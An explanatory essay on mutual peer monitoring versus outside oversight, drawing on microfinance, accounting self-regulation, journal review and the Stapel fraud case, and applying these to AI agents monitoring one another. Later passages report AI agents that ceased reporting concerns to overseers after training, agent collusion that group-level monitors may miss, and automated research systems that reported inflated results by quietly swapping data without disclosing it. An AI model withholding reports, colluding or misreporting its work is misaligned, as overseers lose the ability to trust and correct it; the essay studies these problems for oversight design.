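# Mutual monitoring among researchers and AI agents: can peers replace outside oversight?

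## What is mutual monitoring, and what would it replace?

In mutual monitoring, the members of a group watch one another and report the misbehaviour they notice. The members may be colleagues in a laboratory, borrowers in a village, accounting firms, or AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as code, files and messages. *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) describes "peer monitoring" among small borrowers who vouch for one another's loans. *Quality of performance metrics, informal peer monitoring, and goal commitment* (Gomez-Conde, Lopez-Valeiras and colleagues) lists "mutual monitoring" and "horizontal surveillance" as other names for peer monitoring.

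Mutual monitoring can be very informal. Loughry and Tosi (2008), in *Performance Implications of Peer Monitoring*, include any case in which people notice and respond to what their peers do. They found that workers respond to a colleague's mistake either by correcting the colleague or by gossiping about and avoiding them. Gossip may hurt the colleague, but it may not reach anyone who can act on it, so reporting matters most for catching misconduct.

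External oversight is checking by someone outside the group who does not depend on it and who can demand records and impose consequences. National audit offices are a clear example. The *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013), the principles of their international organisation, INTOSAI, distinguish external auditors, who are outside the audited body, from internal auditors, who work under the head of the department. A company's own compliance office is therefore not external oversight, however strict it is.

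### Four forms

Loughry (2010), in *Peer Control in Organizations*, treats people as peers if they work at the same level or in the same field. This definition covers four rather different practices.

The most familiar form of mutual monitoring in science is review of finished work. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who judge it before publication. They see the paper but usually not the notebooks behind it. Colleagues also monitor each other informally every day. Nobody assigns this monitoring or writes it up, but the colleagues are in the room while the work happens.

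A formal duty to report requires a member who learns of misconduct to tell a particular person or office. It makes silence an offence but doesn't help anyone detect misconduct. *Whistleblowing* usually means any disclosure of wrongdoing by an insider to someone able to act on it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) adopts Jubb's narrower definition, under which the disclosure must be non-obligatory and go to an external entity. An employee who tells the boss because the rules require it is therefore not a whistleblower by Jubb's definition.

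Finally, one firm can inspect another. American accounting firms did this for a quarter of a century, under a programme that their professional body set up in 1977. The Public Oversight Board (2002), which oversaw the programme, described it as other accountants testing whether a firm complied with its own quality control systems. The inspectors compete with the firm they inspect, and they may expect an inspection themselves.

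### The detection chain

Any of these arrangements can stop misconduct only if four things happen in order. Suppose Martin, who works in a biology laboratory, tests a drug on twelve mice, gets a disappointing result, and deletes the data from the three mice that spoil it.

Mutual monitoring requires someone to see the act. Ana, who shares Martin's bench, opens the group's spreadsheet on Friday and finds nine rows where there were twelve on Monday. If Martin had kept the file on his own laptop, his colleagues would not have seen that rows were missing, however honest they were.

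Ana then has to recognise that what she saw was wrong. Laboratories exclude animals for good reasons, such as illness or a dosing error. She needs to know which reasons for exclusion the group agreed on beforehand and see that none applies to the three mice. If Martin had a sound reason that Ana does not know about, she may make a false report, accusing someone who did nothing wrong.

Next she has to report it to the head of the laboratory or to the university's integrity officer. Martin may be her friend, or the next grant may depend on his result, so she may only mention it to another student over lunch.

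Someone with power also has to respond. The officer must open an inquiry, secure the original records and, if Ana is right, get the result corrected. If the officer ignores her email, the drug will continue to look better than it is.

Write *s* for the chance that Ana sees the act, *w* for the chance that she recognises it as wrong once she has seen it, *t* for the chance that she tells someone once she has recognised it, and *a* for the chance that this person acts once told. The chance of a response is the product:

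$$P = s \times w \times t \times a$$

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent of one another. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, *P* comes to 0.06. Six cases in a hundred get a response, although no single step looks hopeless. Even four steps at 0.9 each give only about 0.66. The weakest step also sets a ceiling: while *t* stays at 0.4, a camera over every bench and a tireless integrity officer cannot lift *P* above 0.4. (This is the sum for one witness. Several witnesses complicate it, since one may speak where another keeps quiet.)

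An older model from whistleblowing research covers the later part of this chain. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) starts with a member of an organization who already believes they have evidence of wrongdoing, then follows that person's decision and the authorities' reaction. The detection chain adds two earlier steps because a case can end before anyone has to decide what to do.

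Agents can recognize a problem without reporting it, as a recent experiment with AI agents shows unusually clearly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested agents at successive points in a course of training on collective rewards. In one scenario the agents could take control away from a committee of humans, and none did in 300 runs. At training step 50, every run produced at least one report of a concern to an independent inspector-general. From step 100 onward, at most 7% of runs produced either such a report or a petition to the committee. Recognition of the problem stayed high, so in the formula *t* collapsed while *w* did not. In a separate whistleblowing scenario, the fall reversed after step 170. These simulations are little help in estimating how often Ana would speak up, but they show that a group's awareness of a problem is a poor guide to whether anyone outside will hear of it.

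The final step can also fail on its own. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, some of a hundred agents reported cheating but had no power to stop it (Kumari, *Can AI agents police each other?*, 2026).

### What peers have, and what outsiders have

The case for peer monitoring starts with what peers know about each other. Stiglitz's example was the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to groups of about five farmers who were responsible for one another's repayments. Its default rate was about 2%, against 60 to 70% at some other lenders. A bank officer cannot easily find out what a farmer does with a loan, but the neighbours can, and Stiglitz assumes that they learn it with essentially no effort because they live nearby. He makes the same point about workplaces, where workers often know much better than managers who is shirking. Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with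 joint liability*, add that neighbours can also punish each other easily, in ways that a bank cannot.

The other half of the argument is that peers often understand a colleague's work better than a supervisor does, as Gomez-Conde and colleagues point out. In a specialised laboratory, the only people able to tell a justified data exclusion from an unjustified one may be those at the neighbouring benches. There is some evidence that peer monitoring works. Across 67 work units at a theme park, Loughry and Tosi found fewer behaviour problems where workers corrected one another directly. The link was stronger where supervisors watched less, as one would expect if peers can partly replace a supervisor. This is a correlation, though, and poor conduct in a theme park is presumably much easier to spot than a deleted row in a spreadsheet.

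The lending evidence is weaker than the Grameen figures suggest. Grameen-style lenders also monitored clients closely themselves and promised repeat loans to those who paid, and Ghatak and Guinnane conceded that little evidence separated these effects from the effect of the group. In *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, Karlan and Giné report that a bank in the Philippines removed group liability from randomly selected lending groups, and default had not risen three years later. This suggests that the bank could monitor and enforce the loans about as well as the neighbours could. Local knowledge may still be useful for choosing borrowers, since peers had already screened these ones at the start.

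Closeness can also lead to collusion, a spoken or tacit agreement in which watcher and watched both gain from hiding misbehaviour. Stiglitz's model already includes this possibility. His two neighbours decide together whether to gamble with the bank's money, and if they gamble, they agree not to report it.

Outside oversight can provide the power to compel evidence and financial independence from those being overseen. The US accounting profession's system of self-regulation lacked both. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined that system shortly after the energy company Enron failed. The profession's inspectors had plenty of expertise, but the system could not subpoena records or witnesses. At most it could expel a member or impose penalties that members had agreed in advance to accept. Member firms' dues funded its overseer, the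 Public Oversight Board, whose charter capped its budget at $5.2 million.

In its declarations, INTOSAI calls for the opposite on each count: auditors should be independent of the body they audit, have unrestricted access to information, and have the money and staff they need. It also acknowledges that an audit before the fact can prevent damage but creates an excessive amount of work and blurs who is responsible, while an audit after the fact is more practical but comes once the harm has happened. An outside checker can still depend on the organisation it checks. The watchdog group POGO argues in *Accounting's Big Lie* that the 2002 reform, which gave the auditors of public companies a special regulator, did not fix the basic problem, because auditors still depend on the companies they audit.

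Peers are better at seeing and recognising a problem, and outsiders are better at responding to it. Reporting is the step in the chain where peers have to pass what they know to outsiders, and it is the step where Ana has the most to lose.

### Why have AI agents watch AI agents?

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. A swarm is a large number of these agents running at once and able to communicate. Human overseers struggle with the volume and speed of agents' work. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, people at the AI company Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of its coding agents' activity a week. OpenAI uses a model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review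 arrives about half an hour after the event. Volume is also a problem for investigators. When the research organisation METR examined the swarm that attacked the company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR gave much of the reading to AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

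An AI model that watches another is not necessarily its peer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes ordinary agents from dedicated overseers, which have no stake in the reward that the others pursue. OpenAI's monitor seems to be a dedicated overseer, but it is not external oversight, because the company also runs the agents being monitored. In mutual monitoring, agents in the same swarm would check one another. One advantage is that they see the messages. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that current monitoring is likely to miss coordination that is visible only at the group level. An agent that receives the messages might catch this coordination, but it might also join in.

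A more ambitious version lets peers prevent harm as well as observe it. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, say that a decision process has "peer *k*-oversight" if, whenever harm results, at least *k* agents each had a point at which they could have prevented it, whatever the others did. In their example, six factories dump waste in turn, each into one of two neighbouring lakes, and four loads in the same lake kill its fish. If three agents each control two factories, in the right order, then whenever fish die, two of the agents could each have saved them alone. Two-oversight therefore protects against one rogue agent, and (*k*+1)-oversight protects against *k* colluding rogue agents. The group can respond without waiting for an integrity officer. The theorem guarantees that agents are able to prevent harm, but not that they will notice the danger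 and act.

### Two rival views

On one view, peers are best placed to detect misconduct. They are present when it happens, they understand it, and they can watch for it with little effort, so an outsider who arrives later with legal powers will mostly find what some insider has already seen. If that is right, the sensible policy is to make reporting easy and safe, and much outside inspection is expensive duplication.

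The other view is that mutual monitoring mainly reassures customers and regulators. The watchers share friends, income and habits with the people they watch, so they report very little. Events in American accounting gave this view a good deal of support. In its 2002 letter *Accounting Profession*, the GAO called the auditors' self-regulatory system broken and asked for direct government intervention to create a new oversight body.

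The two views lead to different predictions. If peers are the best detectors, colleagues should report most of the cases that come to light, and a group that loses its outside inspector should behave about as well as before. If peer monitoring mainly provides reassurance, colleagues should turn out to have known about many of the exposed cases for years.

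## Why would anyone take the trouble to watch a colleague?

The argument for using peers as detectors relies heavily on the idea that watching takes them almost no effort. Ana happened to open the right spreadsheet, but checking every file her colleagues touch would take her hours each week, and nobody would thank her for it.

Suppose five people share the proceeds of a project equally. One of them shirks, which costs the group 100, or 20 each. Any of the others could prevent this by watching, but it would cost the watcher 30. Nobody will spend 30 to save 20, so nobody watches, even though the group would gain 70 if someone did, not counting whatever the shirker enjoys by shirking. Economists call this free-riding, where each member would like someone else to pay for the watching.

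More generally, if misbehaviour costs a group of *n* people an amount *L*, watching costs *c*, and a watcher succeeds in stopping it with probability *q*, a self-interested member watches only if

$$\frac{qL}{n} > c$$

If *q* is 1, watching is worthwhile in a group of three, where each person would lose 33. In a group of fifty, the total loss would have to exceed 1,500 before anyone had reason to watch. Even in the group of three, each member would prefer that someone else watch, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma.

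Stiglitz expected this problem in large lending groups, and he counted the ill will a member earns by reporting a neighbour among the drawbacks. Outsiders can free-ride too. Fahad Khalil, David Martimort and Bruno Parigi modelled several principals (people on whose behalf an agent acts) who oversee the same agent. The principals monitor too much when they can coordinate or check one another's monitoring, but otherwise each leaves it to the others and they may do very little.

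### Could better pay make watching unnecessary?

Perhaps the group could pay its members in a way that removes the temptation to shirk. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) is the standard treatment of this problem. Border's notes on the proof, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), describe a team whose members can see only its total output, not one another's effort.

Let member *i* choose effort *aᵢ* at a personal cost *vᵢ(aᵢ)*. The team produces *x*, which depends on everyone's effort, and pays member *i* a share *sᵢ(x)*. Effort is efficient when one more unit of it adds as much output as it costs:

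$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

The member, however, compares the cost with the change in their own pay:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

The two conditions agree only if *sᵢ′(x)* = 1, meaning each member receives the whole of any extra output. If the team shares out exactly what it produces, the slopes *sᵢ′(x)* must add up to 1 across members. They cannot all equal 1, so at least one member always has a reason to do too little.

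The team can prevent shirking without anyone watching if every member forfeits money whenever output falls short. Suppose the shirker in the group of five saves 50 in effort and loses 20 as his share of the damage, so he comes out 30 ahead. If each member must also forfeit 40, shirking costs him 60 and he stops. The 200 in forfeits must leave the group, because the penalty disappears if the members can hand the money back to one another afterwards. Somebody outside has to take the money and insist on keeping it, and that person profits whenever the team fails.

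Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that such contracts do not generally work if the members dislike risk. He also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when output is low. The money stays inside the team because the unpunished member collects it. A laboratory seems unlikely to sign such a contract. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only the joint output.

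Misconduct poses a worse problem for schemes that judge a team by its output, because it may raise that output. Martin made the drug look better by deleting mice. A contract that rewards the laboratory for good results would pay him for the deletion and pay Ana for not noticing it. Such schemes are designed to discourage laziness and can do harm when the danger is deceit.

### Hiring a watcher

In an older proposal, *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) argued that when people produce something together and nobody can tell who contributed what, one person should specialise in monitoring the rest. So that nobody has to monitor the monitor, the paper suggested giving that person whatever is left after paying everyone else, along with the power to change the team's membership. In the five-person example, the monitor would bear the whole loss of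 100 and so would spend 30 to prevent it.

This explains fairly well why firms have owners, but it gives an owner a reason to look for what reduces profit, not for misconduct that raises it. The head of a laboratory whose grants depend on Martin's result is in roughly the same position.

The person who monitors a team does not have to be its boss. *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) asks why a team could not hire its own monitor, and repeats a story that the economist Steven Cheung told and John McManus printed in 1975. An American passenger on the Yangtze saw an overseer whipping the men hauling her boat upstream and demanded that somebody stop him. The captain told her that the men owned the right to haul boats on that stretch and had hired the overseer themselves.

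Hiring a watcher could be worth the money, since four honest members could pay 7.50 each and save 20 each. The towpath story is weak evidence for this, because it is a passenger's anecdote at third hand. The men on the towpath could also tell whether their overseer was doing his job, which is harder with a person hired to check spreadsheets, who can report every Friday that all is well without opening any of them.

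### Making everyone pay

Joint liability makes every member of a group pay for one member's failure. If an outsider charges each of the five a further 15 whenever the shirking gets through, each stands to lose 35 rather than 20, and watching at 30 becomes worthwhile. The Grameen Bank had a stronger sanction, since nobody in the group could borrow again until the group had cleared its debts. The loss of future credit isn't divided among the members, so if another loan is worth 50 to each of them, each loses the full 50.

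In Stiglitz's model, this can work even if neighbours never report each other. To put made-up numbers on his algebra, suppose a safe project succeeds nine times in ten and a risky one five times in ten, and each of two neighbours promises to pay the bank 10 if the other fails. Neither pays anything if his own project fails. Competition forces the bank to pass on what it expects to collect, so it takes 1 off each borrower's interest. Neighbours with safe projects break even on the deal, because a successful borrower pays the 10 one time in ten. If both choose risky projects, a successful borrower pays the 10 half the time but gets a discount of only 1. The two therefore have more reason to choose safe projects together.

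Stiglitz's model doesn't require neighbours to catch each other. He even explains in a footnote that a pact of silence could hold, because if one neighbour reports the other, the other has time to report him back. The drawback is that farmers now bear risks that the bank could bear more easily. Stiglitz proves that borrowers are still better off, but only when the penalties are small.

The bank learns of a default without a report from anyone, because the money doesn't arrive. A university or journal gets no such signal when research is fraudulent. If a university punished the whole laboratory whenever fraud came to light, Ana would have a strong reason to stop Martin before he submitted the paper. Once the paper was out, she would have a strong reason to say nothing, because reporting him would get her punished too. In Tirole's model of collusion, the watched party can buy that sort of silence.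 Joint liability therefore makes colleagues more likely to watch each other, but it may well make them less likely to report the fraud they find.

Members may also sell places in the group. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, imagines a bank that interviews one member of each group and then lends to all of them or to none. A good borrower turns a loan of 1 into *V*. A bad one will lose his loan anyway, so he can offer the whole of it as a bribe to be let in. Take four good borrowers with *V* = 1.5. On their own, each makes 0.5. If they admit the bad one, each also collects a quarter of his loan, and there are four chances in five that the bank interviews somebody else, so each can expect

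$$0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6$$

The group lets the bad borrower in. In Varian's model, it turns him away only if *V* is above 2, no matter how many members it has.

Lending in sequence does better. At Grameen, two members borrowed first, and the others waited to see whether those two repaid. Suppose a good borrower has an even chance of being behind the bad one in the queue, in which case she gets the bribe but no loan. Admitting him is then worth 0.4 to her, less than the 0.5 she makes without him, so she votes no. Peers screen well in this model because the bank lends to them in sequence.

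Joint liability also obliges members to bail each other out, and people who expect a rescue may take less care. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), which studies this problem in insurance, finds that help between family and friends is harmful when they know no more than the insurer, but beneficial when they can see one another's effort perfectly. So whether peers add anything depends on whether they see more than the outsider does. They must also be able to penalise each other. *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000) summarises a model by Besley and Coate in which group lending may reduce reckless borrowing, provided the threat of social penalties for default is strong enough.

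Given this theory, it is rather surprising that default did not rise when the Philippine bank dropped group liability. The borrowers had already screened one another, which might explain it, but Karlan and Giné's second trial makes that less likely. They randomly assigned new villages to group or individual liability from the start, and after two years default rates did not differ between the two kinds of village.

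In both trials, however, borrowers held weekly meetings whether or not they were liable for one another. The trials are therefore good evidence that the financial penalty did little for repayment in these places, but much weaker evidence about whether being seen by one's neighbours mattered. Liability did affect who borrowed. Existing groups grew larger without joint liability, which suggests that it had been putting people off. In the new villages, the bank set up fewer groups under individual liability, perhaps because its loan officers were warier of lending that way.

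### Shame, anger and help

So far the members of the group have cared only about money. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, argue that free-riding should eliminate the effect of profit-sharing in an organisation of any significant size, and they propose peer pressure to explain why the effect might survive. They distinguish guilt, which a person feels whether or not anyone is looking, from shame, which needs an observer. Suppose the shirker who comes out 30 ahead would pay 35 to avoid his colleagues' contempt. A colleague's glance across the room, which takes effort worth far less than 30, is then enough to stop him.

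In a virtual workplace experiment, Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and Rassenti (2015) found plenty of free-riding in teams that shared their earnings. When they added a very weak form of peer monitoring, which was anonymous and allowed no threats or face-to-face contact, teams performed as well as people on individual incentives.

Anger may also lead people to monitor colleagues when self-interest doesn't. In *Mutual Monitoring in Teams*, Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues propose that some people will watch and punish shirkers out of resentment, even when doing so leaves them worse off, which they call strong reciprocity. This explanation doesn't require the group to be small. It found some support in a public goods experiment, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot.

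These results count against the most pessimistic reading of the five-person example. People watch their colleagues, at least when watching takes little effort, and their colleagues respond to it. But the experiments concern effort. Someone who is slacking usually does little to hide it, whereas someone who falsifies data tries to keep a casual observer from noticing. Shame also depends on what the group thinks is shameful. If everyone else in Martin's laboratory drops mice with awkward results, Ana will feel the pressure.

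Varian argues that a principal should prefer a monitor who makes good conduct a dollar cheaper to one who makes bad conduct a dollar more expensive. Both changes make people more willing to do the job properly, but only the first also makes them more willing to take it. On this argument, a colleague who shows Martin how to handle sick animals in his analysis may be worth more than one who inspects his files.

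### When the watchers want the same prize

An employer might try to motivate watchers by making colleagues compete. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) tested how competition affects peer evaluation. Participants prepared letters and envelopes by hand, then counted and rated one another's work. Some earned a fixed rate for what they produced, while others also competed for a prize. The experimenters had independent counts and quality ratings, so they could see when a participant marked a rival down unfairly.

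Participants competing for the prize marked their rivals down. The prize raised effort only when peers could not affect the result. When peers helped decide the winner, participants expected sabotage and worked less hard, because there was little point in filling envelopes that a rival would undercount.

Holmstrom had concluded on theoretical grounds that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information. Here competition distorted the information. The participants had the finished envelopes in front of them and could judge them well, so the distortion came from what they chose to report. Scientists who review a rival's paper or grant application are in a similar position, though a third party can recount a pile of envelopes much more easily than re-review a manuscript.

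### Testing the watcher

The remaining problem is the hired watcher who never opens the spreadsheet. Paying her a salary won't make her look. Paying her for each case she finds gives her nothing if everyone behaves, and tempts her to invent cases. The problem is worst when monitoring succeeds, because if nobody misbehaves, a lazy watcher can report "all is well" every week and be correct, so her record looks the same as a diligent watcher's.

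Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes that the principal occasionally tell the worker in secret to shirk, and make the watcher's pay depend on whether she reports it. The watcher cannot tell a planted case from a real one, so she has to look for both.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the payments work together. Suppose watching costs 30 a week, as before, and the principal plants a case in one week out of ten, at random. The watcher earns 400 for reporting a planted case and pays a fine of 50 for an accusation in any other week. Her options compare as follows.

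| What the watcher does | Average weekly result |
|---|---|
| Looks every week and reports honestly | 0.1 × 400 − 30 = 10 |
| Never looks, always reports that all is well | 0 |
| Never looks, always accuses the worker | 0.1 × 400 − 0.9 × 50 = −5 |

The watcher does best by watching honestly. The worker's pay must also depend on her reports in the weeks when he has orders to work, or he would have no reason to obey. The test requires the principal to accept a little real shirking. Economists call the result virtual enforcement, because people behave as the principal wants almost all the time. If the principal plants cases less often, the shirking does less damage, but the reward for reporting each case must rise in proportion. With a planted case in one week out of a hundred, the watcher would need more than 3,000 for each one she reports.

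If the worker really misbehaves in an ordinary week, the watcher's true report looks false to the principal. Someone would have to check the facts before fining the watcher, or she would soon learn to stop reporting real misbehavior.

A university could try something similar with Ana and Martin. The integrity officer might keep the original data safe, ask Martin to delete three rows from a copy, and see whether Ana says anything. For this to work, the officer must be able to authorise the deletion, keep a private record of it, and reward or penalise Ana afterwards. Ana and Martin cannot arrange the test themselves, because whoever plants it already knows the answer. They could appoint a third colleague to run the tests, but that colleague would control the money and the private record, and somebody would have to check that she used them honestly.

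Martin must also not tell Ana which week is the planted one, because she could then collect her 400 without opening a file and give him half. An officer who plants tests can perhaps rely on the worker's silence when the colleagues are strangers, but this is much less safe when they are friends who share a bench.

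## Does peer review of research catch error and fraud?

A journal can test its reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many they report. Several teams have done this, and reviewers missed most of the errors. A careful reader can find planted errors in the text, but much research fraud leaves no sign there.

### What a reviewer sees

Suppose Martin writes up his drug study and reports that nine treated mice did better than the untreated ones, and that the difference is statistically significant. The reviewer has his argument in front of her, so she can ask whether nine mice are enough, whether the two groups were comparable, and whether the conclusion follows from the numbers.

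She can't tell from the paper's averages and graphs that Martin deleted three of his twelve treated mice, and the results could look just as good if he had invented all nine that remain. Her expertise would help her recognise misconduct, but she has almost no chance of seeing it unless it shows in the published numbers. If the journal asks for his data, Martin can send the spreadsheet with nine rows. To find the missing three, somebody would need the cage records or Monday's version of the file, and the authority to demand them.

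### Planted errors

In 2008 Schroter and colleagues published a test of reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. They took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and put nine major errors and five minor ones into each. They approached 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and that the average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Reviewers also missed most of the errors in a similar test that Godlee and colleagues ran in 1998.

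These counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has enough to recommend rejection and may stop looking. Editors also usually have more than one report. But reviewers do poorly on ordinary manuscripts too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

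Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials, with 616 reviewers, in which journals tried workshops, a self-teaching package, mentoring by a senior reviewer, and feedback from editors. The trained reviewers' reports were about as good as the others'. Results varied between trials and many participants dropped out, so training may still have a modest benefit. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, with or without training, which is enough to read it closely but hardly enough to redo its analysis.

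The journalist John Bohannon ran a more famous test in 2013, when he sent a fake paper to open-access journals and many of them accepted it. His test is weaker evidence about peer review, because a journal that accepts anything for a fee may not have sent the paper to a reviewer at all. He also had no control group of subscription journals, so his result can't show that open-access journals are worse than others.

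### The Diederik Stapel case

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, published invented data for at least seven years and perhaps fifteen. The Tilburg University newspaper Univers, in *Levelt* (2012), dates his first confirmed fraud to a 2004 publication and his first strongly suspected fraud to 1996. Tilburg suspended him in September 2011.

*Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), a news report in *Science*, describes Stapel's method. He would plan an experiment in detail with a student or colleague, down to the questionnaire, and then offer to run it at schools where he said he had special arrangements. Instead of running it, he made up a data file and handed it over for analysis. Many of his students earned doctorates without running an experiment, and people who asked for the raw data got excuses or even threats.

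Three universities set up committees to investigate Stapel. Their final report, the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* ("Flawed Science", 2012), adds that he told colleagues in Tilburg he could have a study run in Groningen, and colleagues in Groningen that he could have it run in Tilburg. Stapel kept his co-authors away from the experiments, so they had little more evidence to judge than a journal reviewer has.

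In a letter to *The Psychologist*, Levelt (2013) and his fellow chairs counted 137 publications that had been seen by 70 co-authors, many journal reviewers and 18 doctoral committees. The investigators established fraud in 55 and found serious evidence of it in another 10. Their report had concluded that "no suspicion of fraud whatsoever arose" among those readers.

Some of the evidence was in print. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees describe an article in which supposedly independent repetitions of the same condition gave identical averages, to four decimal places. In other papers the experimental treatment explained 85% or even 95% of the variation in people's responses, while the average in two leading journals was 22%. Another article reported 24 tests comparing an experimental group with a control group, all with an *F* value below 1. *F* compares the difference between groups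 with the variation inside them. When a treatment has no effect, a comparison of two groups gives a value below 1 about 68% of the time, so the chance of 24 in a row, if the tests are independent, is

$$0.68^{24} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in ten thousand.

Other traces were visible only in the data files, so no journal reviewer could have caught them from a manuscript. People who fill in questionnaires by hand nearly always skip something, but some of Stapel's files had no missing answers. He had also copied scores from one experiment to another, which investigators could easily see once they sorted the rows by score. The committees point out that someone who fabricated data with more statistical skill would have left fewer oddities, so even a very alert reviewer would mainly catch clumsy frauds.

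The investigators themselves could not settle the oldest cases. For the 32 publications from Stapel's years in Amsterdam they had no original data at all, and could say only how strongly the printed results pointed to fraud. (Stapel said through his lawyer that, as far as he could remember, he had committed none in that period.)

Three young researchers in Stapel's own department finally exposed him. They watched him for months, gathered enough detail to show that something was wrong, and went to the head of the department in late August 2011. The department head told the rector, who spoke to the researchers immediately. They risked a lot by reporting Stapel because their careers depended on his department.

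Three other young researchers had already warned faculty managers about irregularities in Stapel's data sets, and two professors had remarked that his data were too good to be true. Nothing came of either. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no suspicion arose. Journal reviewers apparently noticed nothing, but colleagues recognised problems and reported them, and on at least one occasion the people they told did not act.

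Many other colleagues had the evidence and misread it. According to the *Science* report, people who failed to replicate Stapel's results tended to blame themselves, and they meant "too good to be true" as a compliment.

The investigators also found bad practice that fell short of fraud. Error Statistics' *some statistical dirty laundry* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, quotes their examples. Researchers repeated an experiment until it worked and reported only the last attempt, or silently dropped a condition that had gone the wrong way. Some defended themselves by saying that everyone around them did the same. This is a shared blind spot, misbehaviour that all the watchers miss for the same reason. A reviewer who drops awkward conditions from her own papers is unlikely to ask whether an author has done so. Some reviewers may have made matters worse. BioEdge quotes the committees' criticism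 that reviews often strongly favoured telling an interesting story.

One case can't show how well a whole field polices itself, and the chairs said they were not claiming that unsound practices were common in social psychology. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports that the university afterwards gave every doctoral student two supervisors and appointed four confidential advisers to hear suspicions. These reforms strengthen monitoring by colleagues, who had caught Stapel, but don't change journal review.

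### How much misconduct is there to catch?

Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys that asked scientists about misconduct. In seven of them, a pooled average of 1.97% admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). In twelve surveys, 14.12% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified results.

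The share of scientists who cheat may be lower than the second figure, 14%, because several people can report the same colleague. If two scientists in a hundred falsify data and seven different colleagues know about each, fourteen in a hundred will report knowing a cheat. People may also judge their colleagues more strictly than themselves. Either way, colleagues seem to know about a good deal of misconduct.

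Some people lie in self-reports, even anonymous ones, and in several of the surveys Fanelli used, no more than about a third of the people contacted replied. Surveys that asked about "fabrication" or "falsification" got fewer admissions than those that asked about "altering" or "modifying" data. Fanelli thinks the estimates are probably too low, though the softer words may also draw admissions from people who did something fairly innocent.

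A later Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used a method called randomised response to make admissions safer. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and the rest tell the truth. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but if a share *p* of people have cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is

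$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{4}{6}\,p$$

So if 19.5% say yes, *p* is about 4%. Of the Dutch survey's 6,813 respondents, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it in the previous three years. These rates are about twice Fanelli's, even though his covered whole careers. The survey also found that 51.3% often engaged in at least one questionable practice, so a reviewer with habits like those of Stapel's colleagues would not be unusual.

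Official findings of fraud are far rarer than admissions. Fanelli cites two counts of cases that the US government confirmed, which come to one scientist in 10,000 or one in 100,000. If 2% of scientists admit misconduct, then between 200 and 2,000 admit it for each one who is officially found out. The comparison is rough, because many admissions must concern small matters that would never reach a government office. But a gap this large makes it hard to believe that review catches most fraud.

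Inspectors who look at the data find more misconduct. The US Food and Drug Administration routinely audited the data behind clinical studies between 1977 and 1990, and the audits led to findings of serious misconduct against 2% of the investigators. Clinical investigators are not typical scientists, but 2% is much closer to the rate of misconduct that researchers admit to.

### When an AI system does the research

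Some AI systems now carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes one of them, The AI Scientist. Reviewers have accepted some papers by such systems, including at workshops of a major machine-learning conference in 2025.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist v2 and a similar system called Agent Laboratory. They invented a task so that it could not have been in either system's training data. A hidden rule sorts rows of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject", and the system must develop a program that learns the rule.

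In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%. Three of The AI Scientist's 20 runs reported 100%. In five runs, the system had used only part of the data it was given or had generated new data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed this, and some of The AI Scientist's papers also left it out.

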